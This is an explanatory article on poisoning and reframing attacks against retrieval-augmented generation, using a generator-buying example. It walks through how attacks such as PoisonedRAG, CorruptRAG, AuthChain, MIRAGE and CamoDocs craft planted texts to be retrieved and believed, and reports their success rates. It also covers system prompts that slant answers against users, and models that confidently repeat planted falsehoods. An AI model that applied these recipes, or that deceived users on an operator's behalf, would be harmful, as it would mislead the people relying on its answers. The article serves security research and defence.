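# How poisoned sources and reframed evidence in retrieval-augmented generation bias the decisions of people and AI agents

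## How does retrieval-augmented generation work, and where can its evidence be tampered with?

In an AI assistant built with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds documents relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the applications of RAG. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) also includes company knowledge bases, healthcare and online shopping.

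The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). A language model on its own answers from parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. That knowledge goes out of date, and its sources are hard to trace. Lewis and colleagues therefore added a second store of knowledge, a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million 100-word passages. Replacing it with a newer copy updates the model's answers without retraining.

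Anyone who can change the documents a model retrieves can also change its answers, and so can anyone who writes the standing instructions on how the model should present what it finds. In both cases the reader sees an ordinary, fluent answer with sources.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a buyer is choosing between three generators. She gives reliability a weight of 0.5, running cost 0.3 and quietness 0.2. The table shows how each machine would score out of ten if she knew everything about it. A higher score for running cost means the machine is cheaper to run. The numbers are invented.

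| Generator | Reliability (0.5) | Running cost (0.3) | Quietness (0.2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 7.3 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 |

Each total is the sum of the scores multiplied by their weights, so A gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.3. A is the best choice for this buyer. But she doesn't have the table, so she uses an assistant that can search manuals, test reports and reviews, and asks it which generator to buy.

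Before she types anything, someone has assembled a corpus, the collection of documents that the search draws on, which may be anything from a company's files to the open web. Software has cut the documents into chunks of a few hundred words. An encoder, a trained neural network, has turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together.

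When the question arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding as well. The retriever, the component that picks the documents most similar to the question, now needs a way to compare two lists of numbers. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, give in this form:

similarity(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ × ‖E(d)‖)

Here E(q) is the embedding of the question and E(d) is the embedding of a passage. Each is a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in space. The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

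Real embeddings contain far more than two numbers, but two are enough to show how cosine similarity works. If the question is at (4, 3), a passage at (3, 4) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and a passage at (−3, 4) scores 0. A passage at (8, 6) scores 1 even though its vector is twice as long as the question's, because the score depends only on direction.

As Wu and Saxena point out, a retriever of this kind scores passages by relevance alone, regardless of whether they are true. A passage claiming that generator A runs for years without a fault and another claiming that it breaks down every month are both about A's reliability, so both may score high against the buyer's question.

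The retriever then ranks the passages and gives the model only the k highest-ranked ones, called the top-k. This number is small. Lewis and colleagues used five or ten in training, and *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tried two, three and five. All 432 of that paper's test configurations contained poisoned documents, which someone has planted or altered in the corpus to steer the assistant's answers. Going from two passages to five raised the chance that a poisoned one would get through by about 9 percentage points. But a small k also has a drawback, because a single planted passage makes up half of the evidence when the model reads only two.

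Next, software assembles the prompt, the complete text that the model receives. It normally opens with the system prompt. These are standing instructions from the operator, the company or person that configures the assistant, and the user usually cannot see them. The retrieved passages and the buyer's question follow. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, compress the whole procedure into one line:

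y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

A retriever R picks passages R(q, D) from a corpus D for a question q, and a model F produces the answer y from the question, those passages, and an instruction prompt P. Zou and colleagues leave P out of their notation for simplicity, which does no harm in a study of planted documents. But it hides half of the problem, because a misleading prompt can bias the answer just as misleading documents can.

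The model writes its answer from all of this and from its parametric knowledge. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved passage contained it. So the documents influence the answer but don't completely determine it. A person may then read the answer and decide what to do. Or a delegated agent, an AI system that gathers evidence and makes a choice on a person's behalf, may order the generator without anyone reading the answer.

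### Who can interfere

Nouyep and colleagues catalogued attacks on RAG from 43 publications and identified two boundaries where trust becomes an issue. The first is where documents enter the corpus, because an attacker may have written them and they stay there. The second is where retrieved passages enter the prompt, because they can then directly influence what the model writes.

An outsider can cross both boundaries just by publishing. If the corpus comes from the web, a new page or a Wikipedia edit may be enough, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The motive can be commercial. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, showed that carefully crafted website content can lead a model to promote the attacker's products and discredit competing ones.

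A closed corpus keeps this outsider out, but not an employee who has permission to edit the files. Zou and colleagues list such insiders among the possible attackers. At a generator dealer, that might be a salesperson who edits a test report in the company's folder to make the results look better.

Whoever runs the ranker can also tamper with the evidence, without writing any of it, by choosing what the agent reads. In *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults*, Usman (2026) observes that safety evaluations almost always test the model or the user's prompt and never the upstream ranker, which determines what an agent reads just before it acts. To isolate the ranker's effect, his protocol keeps the model, its persona, the topic and the final decision prompt the same and varies only which posts the agent receives and in what order.

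The operator has the most direct access, and has it legitimately. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rulebook for its models' behaviour, ranks instructions by authority. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by the instructions of the developer (OpenAI's word for the operator) and then the user's. An operator's wishes about how to present three generators therefore outrank the buyer's. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know the developer's instructions exist, and that "their goals may not align with the developer's goals".

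Model developers do set limits on operators. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, forbids operators from getting Claude to deceive users in ways that could cause real harm, or to manipulate them psychologically against their own interests. Anthropic adds that Claude might not always behave as the document describes. It is also hard to tell whether an instruction to open every comparison with quietness would break such a rule, since a dealer could call it salesmanship.

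System prompts are also hard for outsiders to check. According to Lawfare, a site on law and security, Anthropic publishes its system prompts while other labs keep theirs private, and the prompts can change quickly. Even if a lab publishes its prompts, outsiders still can't see what a generator dealer has written into its own assistant.

The supplier of a prompt can also tamper with what the model receives, though this party is easy to overlook. People copy ready-made prompts from libraries, and *LLM Whisperer* (2024) examines what happens if the supplier has quietly altered one. Its example is a collection of advertising prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4 on the website of GoDaddy, a company unrelated to OpenAI. The example illustrates the supplier's position and does not accuse GoDaddy of tampering. The user pastes an altered prompt into the conversation herself, so the manipulation can occur even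 when the operator is honest and the corpus has not been tampered with.

Security research focuses on the documents. Nouyep and colleagues found that the threats in their catalogue cluster at ingestion, where documents enter the corpus. They wrote the catalogue for security engineers, so they assume the operator wants honest answers. An operator who wants slanted answers poses a different problem, because the person biasing the assistant also has the power to fix it.

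### Falsehood and reframing

A manipulator can falsify evidence or reframe it. Falsifying changes the facts, for instance by giving generator A a reliability score of 4 when the true score is 9. Reframing leaves the facts as they are but changes what they seem to favour, through selection, order, emphasis or interpretation. For example, an answer might open with two paragraphs on how quiet generator C is and mention reliability only in passing at the end. A fact-checker would catch the false score but might find no errors in the answer about C.

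An attacker can use either method through either route. Zou and colleagues put false claims into the corpus, while Wu and Saxena added factually correct passages that all take the same side of a disputed question. In *The Illusion of Choice*, Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) used both routes at once, putting poisoned sources in the corpus and using a system prompt to instruct the model to reframe what it retrieved.

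| | Through the corpus | Through instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | Someone plants a test report with a false reliability score for A. (Zou and colleagues study attacks of this type.) | The system prompt directs the assistant to give a false reliability score for A. |
| Reframing | Someone plants a batch of accurate articles that all dwell on the importance of quietness. (Wu and Saxena study attacks of this type.) | The system prompt directs the assistant to lead with quietness and play down reliability. (Choi and colleagues combine such instructions with poisoned sources.) |

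Little research seems to focus on using instructions to introduce falsehoods. Perhaps the method is too crude to interest researchers, since the answer's own sources would contradict the invented score.

Falsehood and reframing can be hard to tell apart. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) discusses Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that claimed police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, but only 24 of them were charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. The posts belong in the row for falsehood because they misstated what had happened to those people. They would have been reframing if they had reported the police figures accurately and then devoted the rest of the text to arson.

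### What the table leaves out

A planted document can also contain a command, and if the model obeys it, that is prompt injection. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how such a command reaches the model through the retrieval pipeline, with no part of it coming from the user's question. The command enters the pipeline in the same way as a poisoned document, so Tran and colleagues classify planted documents by whether they serve as misleading evidence or carry instructions.

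The *Model Spec* gives retrieved text no authority, so a model that follows it will ignore an order in a web page unless someone with authority has told it to follow the order. The model cannot ignore the page's content in the same way, because the purpose of retrieval is to use that content. It could therefore respect the ranking of instructions perfectly and still recommend the wrong generator because of a forged test report.

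An attacker who poisons training data acts earlier, by getting false material into the text a model learns from. The falsehood then becomes part of the model's parametric knowledge and can be hard to remove. When Tian and Rizoiu corrected their models with truthful training, this restored the facts but not the decisions that depended on them. A poisoned document in a retrieval corpus influences an answer only when the retriever picks it, and someone who finds it can delete it.

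Models also make ordinary errors without being manipulated. OpenAI's examples of risk distinguish a wrong medication dosage, which it calls an execution error, from a model following malicious instructions hidden in a website. Ordinary errors can lean in one direction rather than scatter, because models can have biases of their own. UC San Diego, in *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users*, reported that summaries by language models changed the sentiment of the reviews they summarized in 26.5% of cases. Customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary than after reading the original review, because the summaries described the product more positively. A slanted answer is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, and an experiment on manipulation needs an unmanipulated assistant for comparison.

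### From a changed answer to a changed decision

Studies of poisoned documents usually report an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions that receive the answer the attacker wanted. The buyer should care about decision accuracy, the share of decisions that match the option known to be best. Measuring this requires a known best option, which is why the generators' true scores are given.

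Changes in decision accuracy are measured in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions correctly 45.7% of the time before reading an AI system's analysis and 57.5% afterwards, a gain of 11.8 percentage points. The relative gain is about 26%, so mistaking it for percentage points would more than double the apparent effect. The overall gain also includes some losses. Analyses by the model GPT-5.1 helped in 25.6% of cases and did harm in 2.4%, for a net gain of 23.2 points.

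A forged report can change the assistant's answer without changing the buyer's decision. Suppose the report lowers A's reliability score from 9 to 8. When the buyer asks for A's score, the assistant gives her the wrong one, so the attack has succeeded in changing the answer. But A's total only drops to 6.8, which still beats B's 6.6, so she buys A anyway. If the report lowers the score to 7, A's total falls to 6.3 and she buys B instead. The totals are equal when A's score is 7.6, so if the forged score is above that, the buyer is misinformed but still buys the right generator.

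Tian and Rizoiu measured a gap of this kind, though they poisoned training data and used no retrieval. They trained eight models on false statements about countries' capitals, a thousand for each country, and trained matching copies on true statements. In direct tests, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. They then set up a game in which a fixed rule picked one of eight city cards based on a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions about the capital. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for the poisoned models than for the copies trained on true statements.

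Some of that gap comes from the design of the game. Its rule tolerates one wrong reply out of seven, while a shopper who trusts a single summary has no such protection. False choices increased when the researchers removed the error correction. The experiment shows that a high attack success rate is no substitute for measuring decisions. But the effect of poisoned retrieval may not be similarly small, because a model using retrieval has the false passage in its context when it answers.

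Counting only how often the attacker's preferred option is chosen also understates the harm. For Gemma-2-9B, one of the models, accuracy fell by 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%, while choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. Replies that partly fit both the true and the false capital could lead the rule to pick a third city that nobody had promoted.

Some decisions were wrong even though the model appeared to have the facts right. In a run with half as many false statements, the rule switched from the true capital to the false one on 18 boards for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 12 of those boards, the model still preferred the true capital in the direct test, so checking its answers fact by fact would have missed the switch.

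## How does a planted document reach the model's answer?

A planted document can change an answer only if the system retrieves it and the model then relies on it. Zou and colleagues designed their 2024 attack, PoisonedRAG, around these two steps, and later attacks on RAG have largely kept this design.

The attacker in these tests chooses some questions in advance and a wrong answer for the assistant to give to each. The attacker can add texts to the corpus but can't read the honest ones, and has no access to the model. In the black-box version, the attacker also can't use or inspect the retriever. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the retriever's internal parameters, as they would if the assistant used a publicly released one.

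### Two conditions that can conflict

Zou and colleagues first write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. With F for the model, R for the retriever and D for the corpus, as before, the attacker looks for the set of planted texts Γ that does the following:

maximise over Γ: (1/M) × Σᵢ 1[F(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = tᵢ]

There are M target questions, and tᵢ is the answer the attacker wants for question qᵢ. D ∪ Γ is the corpus with the planted texts added. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the model gives the target answer and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker maximises the average of these values over the M questions, which is the attack success rate, the share of questions that receive the target answer.

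Attackers can't solve this directly, because they can't see how a change of wording would alter the output of a closed model. Zou and colleagues therefore replace the problem with two conditions that each planted text p should meet:

- Retrieval condition: p ∈ R(q, D ∪ Γ). The retriever ranks p among the top k passages for the question.
- Generation condition: F(q, {p}) = t. The model gives the target answer when p is the only passage it reads.

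Only the retrieval condition is strictly necessary, though they call both conditions necessary. Two texts that each fail the generation condition on their own might still mislead the model together. Meeting the generation condition doesn't guarantee success either, because honest passages the model reads alongside p may contradict it.

The conditions can also conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. When Zou and colleagues planted bare copies of the questions, the retriever picked every copy, but the model gave the target answer only 3% of the time. They also planted the false claims alone. The retriever picked 48% of those texts, and the attack succeeded on 69% of the questions.

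The attacker builds each planted text from two parts, p = s ⊕ i, where ⊕ means joining two pieces of text. The attacker first writes i to lead the model to the target answer, then adds s to bring the whole text closer to the question without weakening the claim in i. With both parts in place, the retriever picked 96% of the planted texts and the attack's success rate rose to 97%.

Those figures come from Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with passages from Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, where a question often requires facts from several passages, the false claims alone succeeded every time. Splitting the text therefore helps only when the claim isn't already similar enough to the question.

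### What the 97% means

For the 97% result, Zou and colleagues asked PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, 100 questions from Natural Questions in the black-box setting. They planted five texts per question in a corpus of 2,681,468 clean texts. For each question, the model received only the five passages that the retriever picked. The retriever picked 96% of the planted texts, so an average of 4.8 of the five passages came from the attacker.

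A planted text can displace an honest one from the passages the model receives. Suppose the generator buyer's assistant searches for evidence on A's reliability and passes the top three passages to the model. Someone has added a forged test report to the documents it searches. The similarity scores are invented for this example.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Rank before planting | Rank after planting |
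|---|---|---|---|
| Endurance test (honest) | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| Forged test report | 0.80 | absent | 2 |
| Owner survey (honest) | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| Repair records (honest) | 0.74 | 3 | 4 (unread) |
| Magazine review (honest) | 0.65 | 4 (unread) | 5 (unread) |

The forged report only needed to score above 0.74, the score of the lowest-ranked passage that the model would otherwise have read, so it could rank below the endurance test and still be included. Including it adds a false passage to the evidence and displaces the repair records. If the forger planted three reports that all scored above 0.82, the model would read only those reports.

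This is also why a large corpus offers little protection. A million more passages about gardening would all score below 0.74 and leave the ranking unchanged. When Zou and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions test on a copy of Wikipedia with about 21 million passages, the black-box attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

Keeping the retriever secret didn't help much either. White-box attackers, who had access to the retriever, got all of their planted texts retrieved, but their success rate with PaLM 2 was 97%, the same as for attackers without access.

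The black-box texts appeared in the retrieved passages for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and they changed none of the answers. An operator who spot-checks an assistant with ordinary questions would therefore probably see nothing wrong.

### How the demands on the attacker fell

PoisonedRAG still requires an attacker to plant several texts and know the exact question. Its planted texts also repeat the question, which makes them conspicuous. Later work removed these limitations, though usually not all at once.

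In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that planting enough texts to outnumber the honest ones takes more resources and is easier to detect. They checked 50 questions from Natural Questions, and for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the right answer. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text instead of five. The text presents the accepted answer as out of date and the false one as its replacement. The attack succeeded 84% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and question set. When they limited black-box PoisonedRAG to one text, it succeeded 52% to 83% of the time.

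CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know both the question and its correct answer. Its simpler version can also fail when the question is asked differently. In one of the paper's examples, the planted text leads the assistant to name the wrong century when someone asks which century it is, but the assistant correctly answers no when asked whether we live in that century. Zhang and colleagues developed a second version to handle related questions like this one. It uses a language model to rewrite the planted text as more coherent false knowledge.

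*One Shot Dominance* (2025) also uses a single text, but targets questions that link several facts. Its attack, AuthChain, writes a self-contained passage that covers every element of the question and adds signs of authority, such as a named institution and a recent date. Averaged over six models, the attack succeeded on 87.0% of questions from HotpotQA, 81.5% from MS-MARCO (a set based on web documents) and 77.8% from Natural Questions. The tests covered only factual questions, not open-ended questions or reasoning tasks.

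In a third single-text attack, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the planted text is a story in which invented events overturn the accepted answer and several authorities endorse the new one. The attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time on four small models, but these results need more caution because the corpora were tiny. In the Natural Questions runs, the corpus held 100 planted texts and only 115 to 127 honest passages, so the attacker had written more than 40% of it. In the MS-MARCO runs, with 9,139 honest passages, the attack succeeded 61% to 63% of the time.

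The ToxicRAG results also vary between runs. The same model and retriever gave 88% on Natural Questions in the main results and 71% in a later comparison of retrievers. That difference is larger than the attack's lead over its strongest rival, which ranged from 0 to 11 percentage points. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each figure comes from one run and that different attacks may have been tested on different questions. They also warn against treating the results as measurements on full-sized corpora.

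The attack in *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require the attacker to foresee how users will word their questions. The attacker starts with a genuine document, such as a biomedical article, and uses a language model to generate questions that different readers, from novices to experts, might ask about it. The attacker then revises a falsified version of the document by testing it against a stand-in retriever and a stand-in model. Chen and colleagues tested the result on real questions that had not been used to write it.

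The paper's headline success rates look higher than the chance that an attack works from start to finish. On BioASQ, a biomedical question set, the retriever picked the planted text in 75.7% of 1,000 trials, yet the paper gives a success rate of 78.3%. Because the success rate is higher than the retrieval rate, it must count only the trials in which the retriever picked the planted text, which is consistent with 593 successes in 757 trials. The attack therefore worked in about 59% of all trials. The same calculation gives about 96% on financial reports and about 75% on questions about news events.

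MIRAGE also measures the conflict between the two conditions. When Chen and colleagues tuned the text for retrieval alone, the retriever picked it in 80.3% of trials, but the text misled the model in only 61.4% of those, or 49% of all trials. When they also tuned it for persuasion, the retrieval rate fell by 4.6 percentage points, but the text misled the model in 59% of all trials.

Giving the model 20 passages instead of five didn't lower that overall rate. The retriever picked the planted text more often, in 95.1% of trials. Once retrieved, the text misled the model less often, in 62.8% of cases, so the attack still worked about 60% of the time. The tests mainly used GPT-4o mini, but the attack also transferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b. The attacker mainly needs a suitable genuine document to start from.

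A planted text that repeats the user's question is easy to filter out, because genuine documents rarely contain a full question in the user's words. The attack in *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves the question out. It combines false content with harmless material on the same subject, then changes words in the harmless part so that the planted texts' embeddings don't cluster tightly. A fluency check limits how odd the changed passages sound.

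This disguise requires some of the work that other attacks avoid. CamoDocs needs ten texts per question, and the attacker must again know both the question and its right answer. On HotpotQA, it succeeded 61.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are averages over seven defences, so they are not comparable with rates from undefended systems.

**Attacks that use the assistant's displayed sources.** Many assistants link to the pages behind an answer, and an attacker can use those links to see where a planted text might work. *The RAG Paradox* presents an attack based on these displayed sources. Chen and colleagues tested what appears to be the same attack, under the name PARADOX, on GPT-4o mini with the same three collections of long documents they used for MIRAGE. They classify it as normally requiring the exact question and some knowledge of the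 corpus, but in this test it had to rely on the same imagined questions as MIRAGE.

On the biomedical questions, the retriever picked the PARADOX text in 38.8% of trials and the attack worked in about 25%. On the financial reports, the attack worked in about 77%. An operator could hide the sources to deny attackers this help, but then honest users couldn't check them.

The table compares the attacks that come with their own full set of tests. The PoisonedRAG results are for the black-box setting. The MIRAGE success rate is calculated over all trials, including those in which the retriever missed the planted text.

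| Attack | Planted texts per question | Honest texts in the corpus | Models tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues) | 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2, Vicuna | 88–99% |
| CorruptRAG (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | The same three collections | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | 84–98% |
| AuthChain (*One Shot Dominance*) | 1 | The same three collections | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 (8B and 70B), DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 74–90% |
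| ToxicRAG (Lu and colleagues) | 1 | 115 to 9,139 | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | 61–91% |
| MIRAGE (Chen and colleagues) | 1 | Long biomedical, financial and news documents | GPT-4o mini | 59–96% |
| CamoDocs (Jung and colleagues) | 10 | 5.2 million (HotpotQA only) | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62% and 55%, averaged over seven defences |

Most of these models are old. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna date from 2022 and 2023, and GPT-4o from 2024. The newest are GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, and Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, both small models within their families. None of the papers in the table gives results for a 2026 flagship model, so the rates don't show how today's strongest systems would do.

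The evidence in *One Shot Dominance* is mixed on whether better models are more resistant to planted texts. With PoisonedRAG limited to one text, GPT-4o gave the target answer on 25% of the MS-MARCO questions, compared with 47% for the older GPT-3.5. With AuthChain, which crafts its text more carefully, GPT-4o gave the target answer more often than GPT-3.5, on 84% of the questions compared with 74%.

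### What the experiments take for granted

Apart from MIRAGE, these attacks assume that the attacker knows the target question. That may be realistic for questions many people ask in similar words, such as which generator is the most reliable. Small differences in wording offer only modest protection. When Zou and colleagues rephrased the questions after planting the texts, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. AuthChain's success rate fell by at most six points for any combination of model and question set, and on HotpotQA it sometimes rose.

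Earlier conversation makes more of a difference. In a test in *One Shot Dominance*, AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61% when three rounds of relevant discussion came before the target question. The paper suggests that this discussion may support the right answer. Someone choosing a generator will probably discuss budget, noise and running hours before asking for a recommendation, so a test that asks the question in isolation may overstate the risk to her.

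The experiments also favour questions with short factual answers. Zou and colleagues chose such questions because a computer can check whether the target answer appears in the reply. But this check would also record a success when a reply mentions the false answer only to reject it. When the researchers read GPT-4's replies, they put the black-box success rate on Natural Questions at 92%, compared with the automatic check's 97%.

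"Which generator should I buy?" is harder to score than "Who runs this company?" because the right answer depends on who is asking. An attacker could aim for a particular brand, and Zou and colleagues name biased product advice as a danger. But they measured their attack success rates on factual questions, and it isn't clear that a model would accept a planted opinion as readily as a planted name or date.

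The assumption that does the most work may be that the attacker can get into the index at all. The researchers put the planted texts there themselves. Jung and colleagues say they assume this access in order to study poisoning in isolation, and Lu and colleagues treat the question of who has it as outside their study. An attacker outside the laboratory must first publish a page, and the assistant's operator or search provider must then include it. The chance of success is a product of three numbers:

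P(false answer) = P(in the index) × P(retrieved, if in the index) × P(false answer, if retrieved)

In MIRAGE's biomedical test this is 1 × 0.757 × 0.783, or about 59%. If only one in five planted pages got into the index (a hypothetical figure), the result would be about 12%. For a company's private files, the chance of getting a page into the index could be zero for an outsider and close to 1 for an employee who can edit the files. *One Shot Dominance* acknowledges that its attack has not been tested where an organisation checks content strictly or restricts access.

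### From a wrong answer to a wrong purchase

An attack may change the assistant's answer without changing the decision. If the assistant repeats a forged 8 for A's reliability instead of the true 9, the attack would count as a success in the kind of experiment described above, but the buyer would still choose A, by 6.8 to 6.6.

The size of the lie needed to change her choice depends on her weights. To overturn A's lead of 0.7, a lie must lower A's score by more than 1.4 points for reliability, 2.3 for running cost, or 3.5 for quietness. The same false answer may therefore change one buyer's choice but not another's, and the forger doesn't normally know a buyer's weights.

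Her question may also be too broad to retrieve the forged report. If she asks which of three generators to buy, the retriever looks for comparisons, and a test of one machine may not rank among the top three results. A forger could put many false facts into one long document, but that seems difficult. When Chen and colleagues tried to falsify facts throughout a document so that it would work for a question about any one of them, the overall success rate fell to between 16% and 19%.

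Two small lies can change the decision even when neither would alone. Suppose the forger leaves A's reliability at the false 8 and plants another text that raises B's score for running cost from 8 to 9. The second lie alone would lift B's total only to 6.9, below A's true 7.3. Together, the two lies put B ahead by 6.9 to 6.8, and she buys the wrong generator. But both texts have to work, so if each had an 80% chance, independently of the other, the forger would change her decision 64% of the time.

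## When does a false document win against honest ones and against what the model already knows?

A planted document may contradict the model's parametric knowledge, the honest passages retrieved with it, or both. Researchers call a clash with parametric knowledge a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a text claiming that the capital of France is London, followed by a question about a country's capital. Documents can also conflict with each other, as when the buyer's assistant retrieves a favorable endurance test of generator A and a forged negative report on it.

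What the model learned in training can help only if it covers the subject. If generator A went on sale after training ended, the model has nothing from training to compare with the forged report, and only the honest documents can contradict that report.

### When the model already knows the answer

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) examines how often documents override a model's correct knowledge. Two models first answered 100 questions without documents. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 49 correctly.

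Each model then answered the questions again, this time given three passages. In the clean condition, all three were Wikipedia passages picked by a search to match the question and its correct answer. In the poisoned condition, all three were false passages written by Llama 3.1 8B. In two mixed conditions, one or two of the three passages were false. The prompt included an instruction to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

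The main measure is the parametric override rate:

override rate = (questions right unaided but wrong with passages) / (questions right unaided)

| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two clean, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One clean, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Even with clean passages, GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 correct answers. With three false passages it lost 42, so the falsehoods account for only about 14 of the losses, or 19 percentage points. Yigit-Sert suggests that the clean passages may have been noisy or incomplete, because software picked them without human curation. The numbers are also small, and Llama's apparent improvement from two false passages to three is a difference of one question.

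The effect on confidence was larger. Yigit-Sert scored the wording of each wrong answer by hand, with 0 for hedged, 1 for neutral and 2 for assertive, and compared the averages with those for wrong answers in the clean condition. With three false passages, the average rose by 1.61 points for GPT-4o and 1.59 for Llama. One false passage among three raised it by 1.17 points for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama.

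Since the scale stops at 2, the wrong answers in the clean condition must have averaged about 0.4 or less, so most of them were hedged. Replies that failed to state the correct fact also counted as wrong, so many of the clean-condition errors may have been replies saying that the passages didn't settle the matter, while the false passages produced firm but wrong answers. In one example, a model put the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion unaided, and at 97 billion after reading false passages, with nothing in its tone to warn a reader.

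Small models seldom answer correctly from memory after reading a misleading passage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examined 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading such a passage. The models repeated the planted claim in 59.6% of the answers, gave another wrong answer in 36.2%, and gave the right answer from memory in only 4.3%. These figures exclude cases where a model declined to answer.

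Telling a model to be sceptical doesn't solve the problem either. In *When Context Misleads: Intent-Guided Decoding* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly without documents. With misleading context, its accuracy fell to 42.0%, even though the prompt told it to put the correct answer first and to treat the context with scepticism.

Much stronger models can fail in the same way. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) gave twelve models outdated documents. GPT-5.5 answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly without retrieval, yet a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. In one test condition, outdated documents overturned 17% to 35% of correct answers about software and up to 91% of those about medicine.

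One possible reason is that models use their own knowledge mainly when the retrieved text looks useless. *LIR³AG* (2025) classified the reasoning in models' responses and found that 58.8% relied on the retrieved text, while 39.0% reconciled it with the model's own knowledge, usually when the text was irrelevant. Attackers make planted documents relevant so that the retriever will pick them, and that relevance may also make the model less likely to check them against what it knows.

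### One good document against one bad one

Health questions are a harder test for an attacker because developers train models to resist medical misinformation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. The questions came from TREC, a long-running series of search system evaluations. Human assessors had already labelled web pages for each question as helpful or harmful, depending on whether the pages agreed with the medical consensus.

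The researchers added six kinds of machine-written adversarial documents. Two were rewritten or paraphrased versions of harmful pages, and a third inverted the facts in helpful pages. Two more imitated examples of harmful pages, one using examples from the same question and the other using examples from other questions. The last kind, "Liar", was written from scratch to defend the wrong position.

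Six models answered the questions, given one document at a time: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Phi-4, Llama 3 8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether each answer took the correct side. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to neutrally worded questions for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
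|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful page | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful page | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Harmful page, rewritten | 60.7 | 55.9 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| Harmful page, paraphrased | 62.9 | 57.7 | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| Helpful page, facts inverted | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| Imitation, other questions | 20.5 | 25.3 | 59.6 | 73.6 |
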